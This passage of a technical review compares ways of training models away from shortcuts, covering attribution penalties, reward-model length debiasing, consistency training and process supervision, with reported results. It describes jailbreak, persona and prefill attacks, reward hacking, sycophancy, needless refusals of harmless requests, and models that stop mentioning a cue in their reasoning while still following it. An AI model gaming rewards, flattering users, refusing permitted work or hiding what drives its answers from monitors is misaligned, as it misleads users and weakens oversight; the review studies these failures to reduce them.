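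The comparison favours the penalties in one respect, because Friedrich and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its accuracy on the test images, where the squares were no longer informative. Designers who had such images could train on some of them instead. Designers without them would have to guess the strength, a setting that counterexamples don't have. A poor guess could work badly, since the best strengths ranged from 0.1 to 1,000,000, and HINT's best value on digits was 10,000 times its best value on clothing.

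No method raised accuracy on the skin lesions. The test set excluded images with the known patches, but the researchers suspected that other misleading features remained in the photographs.

### Incomplete masks and few annotations

Experts may mark only part of an irrelevant feature. When the masks covered only half of each square, the accuracy gain from the input-gradient penalty on digits fell slightly, from 19.9 points to 19.6, while the gain from counterexamples fell from 20.0 to 6.7. On clothing, the penalty's gain fell from 31.1 points to 24.2, and the gain from counterexamples fell from 29.4 to 3.4. A half-randomized square still shows the original shade in its other half, so a network trained on the edited copy can still learn the shortcut. The penalty probably did better because the whole square had one shade, and a network that learns to ignore half of it is less likely to rely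 on the rest.

The penalty also needed fewer annotations than counterexamples did. Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen masks, in a training set of 60,000 images, were enough for the input-gradient penalty to stop the model relying on the decoy squares. Counterexamples needed considerably more. On Ross and colleagues' coloured images, the penalty normally needed masks on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to switch the model to the other rule. Including the annotated examples in every training batch cut this to 50. Ghitu and colleagues' method worked with masks on only 20% of the training examples, though the quality of annotations matters as well as their number.

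Thousands of images in which the shortcut still works can outweigh a few counterexamples, as in the two-weight model when only 2% of the examples were flipped. But a program can make many counterexamples from one mask by filling the marked region with different random pixels each time. Counting annotations therefore overstates the effort the data remedy requires when the irrelevant feature is easy to cut out.

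Friedrich and colleagues also tried meaningless masks, which marked neither the square nor the digit and so should have had no effect. With contextual decomposition, these masks raised accuracy on digits by 17.8 points, nearly as much as correct masks did, so that method's gains can't have depended much on what the expert marked. With influence functions, meaningless masks lowered accuracy by 22 points on digits and 37 on clothing.

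Most of the losses also worked on a network that had already learned the shortcut. After 50 rounds of ordinary training on the decoy images, adding any of the losses except those based on influence functions or contextual decomposition restored test accuracy.

### Explanations that look clean only to one method

Friedrich and colleagues used three attribution methods to measure how much of the decoy square each trained network appeared to use. Their wrong-reason score is the share of the marked region where attribution exceeds a threshold, so zero is best. LIME is the only one of the three methods that none of the training losses used. It estimates attribution by altering parts of an image and fitting a simple model to the resulting predictions. These are the scores for digits.

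| Training | Measured by input gradients | Measured by GradCAM | Measured by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| GradCAM penalty | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Counterexamples | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

Each penalty produced a nearly perfect score on the attribution method used in training and much worse scores on the others. A designer who checked the network with that same method would conclude that it ignored the square completely. For the network trained with the input-gradient penalty, this would be close to right, because its test accuracy matched that of a network trained without squares, so LIME's 32% probably overstates how much it used the square. An attribution method can therefore understate or overstate a network's reliance on a feature, and designers need a behavioural test to find out which method is right.

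On the skin lesions, the input-gradient penalty improved the explanations but not the predictions. It cut the wrong-reason score, as measured by input gradients, from 33% to 17%. On a test set in which the benign images had patches, an ordinary network scored 93.0%, compared with 88.4% on the set without patches. With the penalty, the scores were 94.2% and 88.1%, so the gap grew slightly. Heo and colleagues suggest that images with patches may be easier to classify for other reasons, which makes the gap an imperfect measure of reliance on the patch. Still, the gap provides no evidence that the penalty reduced that reliance.

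Other evidence also suggests caution. Ghitu and colleagues cite work showing that imperceptible changes to an input can drastically alter gradient-based attributions without changing the prediction. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report that simple ways of using attention weights to identify which words influenced a language model's output, such as averaging the weights, are unreliable. Attention predicted the effects of removing words well only after they trained a further model on measurements of those effects.

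### Removing one wrong reason does not supply the right one

An attribution penalty rules out a feature but doesn't specify which of the remaining features the model should use. After Friedrich and colleagues penalized the coloured patches, attribution maps showed the network relying partly on dark corners in the photographs, a shortcut they had not known about. The same problem arose in the two-weight model with the unnoticed feature x3. The penalty did help the researchers notice this shortcut, so they could have marked it and trained again.

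Suppressing a shortcut can also make a model worse at the most important part of its task. In Heo and colleagues' skin-lesion experiments, the gradient penalty made the network rely less on the patch and raised accuracy on benign images without patches from 56% to 67%, but it lowered accuracy on cancerous images from 80% to 63%.

HINT, which rewards a network for relying on the right features, left accuracy on the clothing images at 58%. A network can use both the shoe and the square, and rewarding it for using the shoe doesn't penalize it for using the square. Experts also often find it easier to point out an irrelevant feature than to specify every relevant one.

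Even a correct list of relevant features doesn't specify how the model should use them. Ross and colleagues describe a model that predicted hospital readmission for patients with pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma are at greater medical risk, but the hospitals had given them better care, and the data reflected the results of that care. Penalizing the use of asthma would make the model ignore it, but the designers want asthma to raise the estimated risk. A mask can't express this, though a counterexample could if someone knew what would have happened to the same patient without the extra care.

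### Reward models and traits that have no location

Length can't be masked like a patch in a photograph, because it is a property of the whole answer and not of any particular word. Researchers who want a reward model to ignore length have therefore penalized the statistical relationship between length and reward. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that counterfactual examples would be ideal but are hard to produce, since it is difficult to write a 50-word version of a 100-word answer that differs only in length. Srivastava and colleagues faced the same difficulty with Crome's edits.

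Wang and colleagues sort the answers into groups, or bins, by length and penalize differences in how the reward model scores each bin. They measure the difference between two bins, P and Q, by the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD(P, Q) = max over f of (average of f in P − average of f in Q)²,

where f ranges over a family of smooth functions of the score. If f could only be the score itself, this would be the squared difference between the bins' average rewards. A wider family also detects differences in spread and shape. The full loss for a pair of answers is

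−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where r is the reward, σ is the logistic function and the sum covers every pair of bins m and m′. The same loss works for any trait that designers can use to sort answers into bins.

The "unconditional" version of the penalty compares all the answers in each bin. The "conditional" version compares preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. If preferred answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the unconditional version would teach the reward model to undervalue that information by making long and short answers score the same overall. Under the conditional version, the reward model can still score preferred answers higher, as long as short preferred answers score as well as long ones.

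The researchers used each reward model to train the language model Llama-3 8B, then tested the trained models for several biases. In the sycophancy test, they added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected answer otherwise. For the review data sets, they made every positive training review mention a particular concept, such as food. A bias score of zero means that mentioning the concept does not change the model's predictions.

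| Test | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 answers used the phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Yelp, "price": bias | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Yelp, "price": accuracy | 71.5% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| IMDB, "music": bias | 13.5 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, "music": accuracy | 74.0% | 88.4% | 55.7% |
| Demographic discrimination (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

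The sycophancy result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that used the phrase in 49 of its 50 answers to a prompt would still count as a success on that prompt. The user's suggested answer in the prompt template was also correct, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the penalty weakened a link between a phrase and reward, but not that the model became more willing to correct a mistaken user.

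On the IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty cut the bias by about 60% to 80%, depending on the concept, but accuracy fell to between 55% and 69%. Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy and no concept bias, so a low bias score means little without the accuracy. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy but reduced the bias by much less. Neither version was consistently better, and the researchers leave the reasons for the trade-off to later work.

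For length, Wang and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary reward model that subtracts points for long answers. Both versions of their method balanced answer length and quality better, with quality measured by how often the trained model beat its starting point. With a stronger penalty, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher.

Under the paper's causal assumptions, if changing an answer's length never changes its score, then a reward model's scores must be statistically independent of length, but the converse does not hold. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to long answers on half of the questions and to short answers on the other half, by the same amount. Long and short answers could then have identical score distributions, and the penalty would be zero even though length affects every score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that requiring independence narrows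 down the possible reward models but does not guarantee the right one.

There has been little direct comparison with rival methods. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests another way to reduce sycophancy, using flattering but wrong answers, but does not compare it with Wang and colleagues' method because that method's code was not public.

### When a model trains against the corrected reward

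If a reward still depends on length, that dependence can strongly affect a model trained to maximize it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a fixed critic to score a language model's answers and varied how strongly they corrected the scores for length. With no correction, the answers became 35% shorter during training. They became 4% shorter and 13% longer at two intermediate strengths, and 34% longer with full correction. The paper attributes both the shortening and the lengthening to the model exploiting the reward. The model trained with full correction still scored highest on a mathematics competition, at 29.2% compared with 25.0% for a model trained with all the correct answers. Changes in length alone therefore don't show whether a correction has helped.

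The relationship between length and reward can be nonlinear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a second model to predict the reward from length and penalizes the correlation between that prediction and the actual reward. It alternates between training the two models, so the predictor is updated as the reward model changes. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, the ordinary reward models gave shorter answers to mathematics questions higher scores, the opposite of the usual bias. The factored model's scores were almost constant across lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

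A correction may not carry over to new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to reward models and then tested them on a different benchmark. The correction made the bias worse in one 8-billion-parameter model, raising the correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44. Two other models of the same size, which had already been trained against length bias, showed no significant change.

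Removing one bias can also leave or encourage another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single trait shifts training pressure to other traits. It cites an experiment in which training a model to sound warmer made it more sycophantic while shortening its answers from 877 characters to 734. A developer who tracked only length would have seen an improvement. The paper also points out that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information in longer answers, so the ideal correlation is probably not zero.

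### Attribution penalties on large models

Researchers have applied independence penalties to language models with billions of parameters, but there is little evidence that attribution penalties work at that scale. Ghitu and colleagues' largest models were ResNet-18, an image network, and BERT, both small by current standards. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which uses attribution to study language model failures, still presents attribution as a promising future signal for alignment training. It warns that gradient-based scores for individual tokens can be noisy.

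Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, tried to avoid the need for expert masks. They trained RoBERTa on three kinds of text, such as film and hotel reviews, and tested it on a fourth. Their method marks the quarter of tokens with the highest attribution in each text as suspicious and penalizes reliance on them. The marking rule cannot distinguish a misleading username from a useful word such as "excellent" when both have high attribution.

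The gains were small. When the new texts were tweets, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) dropped by 0.244 with the penalty and by 0.260 without it. Four established methods that don't use attribution had drops between 0.238 and 0.264, and the differences between the strongest methods were within the statistical uncertainty. Harkare and colleagues had also hoped that changes in attribution between two kinds of text would predict how badly a model would do on the new one. They tested this in two ways and found correlations of 0.21 and 0.007, which are too weak to be useful.

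Applying the original penalty to a chatbot would raise further problems. The masks would have to mark which words are irrelevant, and that changes with the request. The word "kill" should affect the answer to a question about poisoning a neighbour but not the answer to one about stopping a frozen program. The method also has to differentiate through the input gradient at each training step, which helps explain why it took five times as long as ordinary training even on small images.

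*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies a related signal to larger models in a different way. The method uses how each training example would change the model's weights, and modifies the updates from examples that seem to encourage shortcuts. It identifies these examples partly by how poorly their updates align with updates that improve validation performance, so it requires validation data on which the shortcut doesn't work.

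*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses attribution to decide what new training data to write. Safety training can teach a model to refuse any request that contains an alarming word. The method masks words in a request one at a time to find those that most affect whether the model refuses, then creates harmless requests containing them. An additional training term keeps the model's decisions consistent when the usual chat formatting is hidden. In tests on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the full method reduced unnecessary refusals by over 58%. If attribution picks out the wrong word, the method adds an unneeded training example, which does no harm as long as its label is correct. The same mistake in an attribution penalty would train the model to ignore a word that matters.

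## Matching outputs or matching activations in language models

In consistency training, designers write two versions of a request, one clean and one with an added cue that should make no difference, such as the user's opinion about the answer. They then train the model to produce the same output, or the same internal activations, with the cue as without it. The model's own behaviour on the clean version is the target, so nobody has to supply the right answer. Designers also don't have to mark the irrelevant words in each input, as they would for an attribution penalty.

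A language model can be trained so that either its output or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, match between a clean prompt and an altered version of it. Matching outputs is a form of counterfactual training data, because the altered prompt becomes a new training example with the answer to the clean prompt as its label. This is much like editing a reward model's training example without changing its label. Matching activations is a direct constraint. Both methods start from the same pairs of prompts, so they allow the closest like-for-like test of counterfactual data against direct constraints on language models.

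### One prompt pair, two losses

In an example from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), the clean prompt is "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4." The altered prompt puts "I like answer A, but what do you think?" in front of it.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches outputs. The model first answers the clean prompt, say with "B". The developers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the altered prompt by minimizing

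L_BCT = −Σ_t log p(y_t | altered prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the clean answer. If the user's opinion has lowered the probability of "B" to 0.4, the loss is 0.92. Once training has raised the probability to 0.95, the loss is 0.05. When the clean answer includes written reasoning, the sum covers the reasoning too.

Activation consistency training (ACT) instead matches the residual stream, the running set of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Its loss is

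L_ACT = average over t and l of ‖h_t,l(altered prompt) − h⁰_t,l(clean prompt)‖²,

where h_t,l is the activation at token t after layer l, and h⁰ is the same quantity in the original model, which stays fixed. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, in this case the question and its two options. Those tokens are identical in the two prompts, but their activations are not, because a language model's activations at each token depend on the tokens before it. Training pulls the activations back towards what they would have been if the user had not mentioned A. It never uses an answer.

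Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations could work by copying activations from clean prompts into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it processed altered versions of those prompts. The model then resisted the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying the activations of a single middle layer raised the rate to only 65%.

BCT is the older method. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) used it to train GPT-3.5 on one kind of cue, a user suggesting an answer. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. On new tasks, this excess fell from 23 percentage points to 3 for the trained cue, and from 43 to 27 on average across eight other biases. Further training on clean prompts alone reduced the two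 figures only to 16 and 38. BCT had almost no effect on the model's tendency to change its verdict when two options swapped places, perhaps because that bias involves no added text for the model to ignore.

### The Google DeepMind comparison

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. As baselines, they included fine-tuning on "stale" answers from an older model and direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the clean answer relative to the answer the model gives when the cue is present.

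The first test measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. After training on other question sets, the models answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Each prompt included a wrong answer suggested by the user. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model resisted the suggestion.

| Model | Untrained | Stale answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
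|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

ACT and BCT finished within 2.5 points of each other on every model, so Irpan and colleagues call them equivalent. The gap was largest on Gemini, where BCT gained 3.2 points and ACT gained 0.7, which was within the margin of error. ACT also lowered Gemini's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 90.3% to 87.8%, while BCT lowered it to 89.1%. Training on stale answers from GPT-3.5 lowered it much further, to 66.4%.

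ACT also fell well short of the result that had motivated it. After training, Gemma 2 2B resisted 64% of wrong suggestions, compared with 86% when the researchers copied the activations in directly. However, they copied activations across the whole prompt, while the training covered only the shared ending.

The second test covered jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request, for instance in role-play, so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. The next table shows how often, in percent, each model answered wrapped harmful requests from the ClearHarm test set and harmless but suspicious-looking requests from WildJailbreak.

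| Model | Harmful: untrained | Harmful: ACT | Harmful: BCT | Harmless: untrained | Harmless: ACT | Harmless: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

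BCT blocked many more jailbreaks than ACT on every model. On a second set of harmful requests, BCT cut Gemini's jailbreak rate from 47.2% to 8.4%, while ACT cut it to 24.0%. But BCT also made the models refuse more harmless requests, especially Gemini. ACT barely changed these refusals, except possibly on XSTest, another set of harmless requests. The share of XSTest requests that Gemini answered fell from 89.5% to 81.4% with ACT and to 77.9% with BCT. ACT's drop is only seven requests out of 86, and the margins of error overlap.

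Some of BCT's needless refusals came from how the researchers chose the final model. They picked the settings with the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, but some other settings led to fewer needless refusals with smaller safety gains. They expected that in practice developers would add examples of harmless requests to the training data, but this test didn't include them.

ACT was neither too hard to train nor much more effective than BCT, although Irpan and colleagues had expected one or the other because ACT constrains the computation itself. The two methods do seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the answers to the two prompts more alike while their activations moved further apart, and ACT made the activations more alike without much reducing the BCT loss. Using both on Gemini worked about as well against jailbreaks as BCT alone. ACT's loss had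 a weight of only 0.0001, so BCT may have had far more influence on training.

BCT is probably easier for developers to adopt, since it needs only ordinary fine-tuning and no access to activations. But ACT can take little compute. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) computes the clean activations once and stores them, so each training step processes only the altered prompt. BCT for the same models has to train on the full clean reasoning as well as the answer.

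A newer variant of output matching may reduce BCT's side effects. BCT trains on answers the model wrote before training. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), the model responds during training, and the same model with the contrasting prompt supplies the training signal for that response. This lowered the sycophancy rate from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the usual fine-tuning lowered it to 11.2%. It also largely avoided the usual method's losses of ability, which included a 28-point drop on a mathematics test.

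### Attention and MLP targets

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the information at each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds a consistency target for each part.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares where the model attends. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head spreads its attention over the preceding tokens in proportions that add up to 1. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and altered proportions, averaged over layers, heads and shared tokens. This divergence is zero when the proportions are identical and can't exceed a fixed limit. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the clean and altered activations inside each MLP, using 1 minus the cosine of the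 angle between them.

Gautam and colleagues tested the methods on sycophancy, jailbreaks and four other failures. The first two rows of the table give averages over five models, and each of the other rows covers one 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

| Failure | Untrained | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: share of the cue's effect remaining | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
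| Jailbreaks: harmful requests answered | 35% | 36% | – | 27% | 37% |
| Personas: harmful identity adopted | 93% | 0% | 39% | 49% | 0% |
| Prefills: extra harmful requests answered | 36% | 0% | 80% | 36% | – |
| Repeated rejection: replies showing high distress | 62% | 0% | 90% | 85% | 89% |

The methods with internal targets clearly did best on sycophancy. BCT removed only about a fifth of the cue's effect, a much weaker result than in the Google DeepMind study, where it matched ACT. The two studies used different training settings, so at least one of the rankings probably depends on those settings. The internal methods' success largely failed to carry over to a separate set of questions that tests agreement with users' stated views, where the sycophancy rate started at 90% and stayed between 78% and 84% under all four methods.

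AttCT did best against jailbreaks on average. It cut their success rate from 49% to 24% on Gemma 3 27B, but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything before training.

In a persona attack, the user supplies harmless-looking biographical facts until the model starts answering as the person they describe. Gautam and colleagues trained on facts about Hitler and tested the model with 44 figures. BCT stopped the model from adopting any of the personas, and training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well. MLPCT also stopped persona adoption completely, but when the facts described benign figures, the average rating of the model's answers to questions about values fell from 90 to 60 out of 100.

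A prefill attack writes the beginning of the model's reply so that the model seems to have agreed already. ACT matches activations on the prompt, but text added to the reply can't change those activations because each token can draw only on earlier tokens. The clean and altered activations are therefore identical from the start, and the loss gives no useful signal. BCT trains the model's predictions within the reply, where the attack has its effect, and it eliminated the extra compliance the attack caused. On Gemma, ACT raised extra compliance from 36% to 80%, which an almost empty training signal doesn't readily explain.

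In the rejection test, a user rejected every answer for 20 turns without giving a reason. The untrained model's replies sounded increasingly distressed. BCT trained the model to give the calm answer it would have given to the original question, and highly distressed replies disappeared by the last turn. The three internal methods made highly distressed replies more common on ordinary requests and left them at about 90% on puzzles. Most of the long conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so these methods had little to match.

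The last failure comes from inoculation prompting. Developers who have to train on harmful examples add an instruction describing the bad behaviour, so that the model ties the behaviour to that instruction. Three models trained this way behaved well without the instruction but gave misaligned answers in 29% to 40% of cases when it was restored. Gautam and colleagues then used BCT to teach each model to answer with the instruction present as it did without it. Training on fewer than 200 examples per model cut the misaligned answers by 96% or more, and paraphrases of the instruction also lost most of their effect. Gautam and colleagues did not try the internal targets on this problem.

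These results suggest that matching activations can work very well when a short cue surrounds a question that both prompts share, but that designers need to train the output when the failure develops in the reply or over a long conversation.

### What transferred from one failure to another

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one failure reduced others. BCT on jailbreak data cut the effect of sycophantic cues by 58% and lowered average frustration on the puzzles from 4.50 to 0.81 on a 10-point scale, but it did not reduce jailbreaks themselves, which succeeded 49% of the time before training and 51% after. MLPCT on sycophancy data reduced the extra compliance caused by prefills from 52% to 34% on one test set, but raised average frustration to 5.91.

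The paper's most striking example of harmful transfer is doubtful. The main text reports that BCT against frustration raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. An appendix gives the same two figures as the model's refusal rate on harmful requests, which would mean the training made the model much safer.

The persona tests provide clearer evidence of harm. When the biographical facts came before the question, the model trained against frustration did better than the untrained one, scoring 62.5 out of 100 compared with 52.6. When the same facts came after the question, training lowered the score from 77.8 to 48.0. The researchers think the model had learned to cooperate calmly with whatever the user wanted, including playing a role.

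### Ignoring the cue even when it is right

A user's opinion is sometimes correct, and the designers presumably want the model to give it some weight in those cases. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether models do this after consistency training. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same data with each of BCT, ACT, AttCT and a newer method, rate matching. They always put the training cue before the question.

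All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less. But on questions that the models got wrong without help, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The loss for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the loss for wrong ones.

This is the same kind of ambiguity that consistency training is supposed to remove. "Ignore what the user suggests" and "judge what the user suggests on its merits" are different goals, but a model can minimize any of the losses by ignoring the cue. Including some correct cues in the training data doesn't help, because the target is still the model's clean answer. Gemma's clean answer disagreed with the cue on 144 of the 239 training questions where the cue was right.

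Gupta and colleagues tried adjusting BCT's targets for whether the cue was correct. The models then kept more of the benefit of correct cues but resisted wrong ones less. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach from another study, which used cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Its models kept their performance when the cue was right. However, that approach needs correct answers for training, a requirement consistency training was meant to avoid.

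The methods' effectiveness also depended on where the cue appeared. In one comparison of cues that were initially about equally strong, ACT removed 82% of Llama's wrong-cue following when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than 10% of wrong-cue following on both models. Training BCT with cues in four positions extended its effect to the end of the prompt, but halved its effect at the front on Llama. A designer therefore needs to know both the cue and the forms it is likely to take.

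After training, cues still influenced the models' answers through a few attention heads that earlier work had identified as carrying this influence. Gupta and colleagues corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining cue-induced errors by resetting those heads to their values without the cue. All four methods seem to reduce the cue's influence through these heads, despite training on different targets.

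### Copying the faults of the clean behaviour

Consistency training can only extend behaviour that a model already shows on clean prompts. If the model answers a clean prompt badly, training makes it give that bad answer more reliably. Irpan and colleagues guarded against this in their jailbreak tests by keeping only requests that the model had refused in their clean form. Such filtering requires someone to judge the clean answers, so the method is label-free only where those answers are already good.

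In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to show one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. For ACT and BCT, they ran 20 trials per fault. The table gives the average change in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points.

| Fault trained into the model | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
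| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a misleading feature of reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking, but they tended to increase sycophancy. ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 trials, a clear sign of harm. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, which is close enough to half that chance could explain the result.

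The sycophantic models had learned a proxy goal. Their training data consisted of mathematics problems in which the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it. Both "confirm correct answers" and "confirm the user's answer" fitted those examples equally well, and the models also confirmed wrong answers after training.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the Google DeepMind result to the models' starting behavior. Ordinary models usually answer clean prompts without sycophancy, but the models they studied were often already sycophantic on clean prompts. This explanation doesn't fully fit the paper's sample prompt pair, where the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and offers no opinion to agree with. However, the models' sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, which may have appeared in their clean answers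 too.

Africa and Mani also suggest that a fault is more likely to survive consistency training if it is stable. Reward hacking took many forms, while sycophancy looked much the same from one answer to the next. The change in sycophancy also depended on earlier training. Across the consistency methods, it rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in versions that already had instruction tuning. They recommend fixing stable faults before consistency training and testing for new ones afterwards.

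### Removing the mention of a cue

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that a cue influenced its answer, which helps people who monitor it. Output matching can remove this evidence. The clean prompt contains no cue, so the clean answer never mentions one, and training on that answer with BCT discourages the model from mentioning it. The model may then stop mentioning the cue even if it still affects the answer.

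*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in two open models. When a cue was present and the models switched to the cued option, BCT made them much less likely to mention the cue, including for kinds of cue that were not in the training data. Similar fine-tuning without cues had little effect. Reasoning that no longer mentions a cue is therefore weak evidence that the cue no longer influences the answer.

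Their reply is rate matching, which constrains only how often the model makes a particular choice. The model answers each version of a question many times. Let p be the share of answers that pick the cued option when the cue is present, and p_ref the share without it. Each answer to the cued version then earns the reward

r = −(p − p_ref) · (T − p),

where T is 1 if the answer picks the cued option and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model picks that option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that picks it earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other answer earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the cued option less common until the two rates match and the reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning says about the cue.

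Rate matching reduced the influence of the trained cue less than BCT did. On other cues, it did as well as BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and better on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. It largely preserved mentions of the cue, except for the trained cue on GPT-OSS-20B. Imran and colleagues don't consider this guaranteed, because rewards on final answers can still change the reasoning indirectly.

The method needs few questions but a lot of computation. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions, each in two versions, with 128 answers to each version, or 16,384 answers in total. BCT needed about 2,000 examples, each with one clean answer, to have a significant effect.

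Rate matching can also be gamed. A model that always picks the same letter satisfies it perfectly, because the cue never changes the choice. Gupta and colleagues saw something close to this when they applied rate matching to Gemma 2 2B, which ended up answering D on 54% of questions without a cue. The model at first seemed to resist cues well wherever they appeared. After the researchers corrected for its bias toward D, rate matching had removed only 18% of wrong-cue following when the cue came just after the answer options, compared with 36% for BCT.

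## Supervising the steps of the reasoning

Consistency training can stop a cue from changing a model's answer, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning behind the answer is sound. Outcome supervision doesn't either, because it gives feedback only on the final result. Process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps. It is a direct constraint because it can distinguish between two ways of solving a problem even when both give the right answer.

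### A right answer from wrong steps

Suppose an egg tray has two rows with two eggs in each row, and a model has to work out how many eggs three trays hold. It writes:

1. Add the number of rows to the number of eggs in a row: 2 + 2 = 4 eggs per tray.
2. Multiply by the number of trays: 3 × 4 = 12 eggs.

The answer is right, so outcome supervision gives the solution full reward, even though the first step adds when it should multiply. With five eggs in each row, the same method would give 21 eggs instead of 30. Outcome supervision would need a problem like that one to expose the mistake, whereas a labeller who reads the steps can reject the first step straight away.

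This works only because the model wrote down its rule. If it had written just "2 + 2 = 4 eggs per tray", a labeller could reasonably have read that as two rows of two and marked it correct.

A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps to score each step of a new solution, while an outcome reward model learns from labels on final answers. Developers can use either one to pick the best of several solutions or as the reward in further training.

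### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In the outcome version, the model saw five worked examples, generated its own solutions and trained on those that ended with the right answer. In the process version, it learned to imitate every step of the solutions that people had written for the data set.

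Each model then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The last column gives the share of problems the model got right whose solution still contained a wrong step.

| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
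| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

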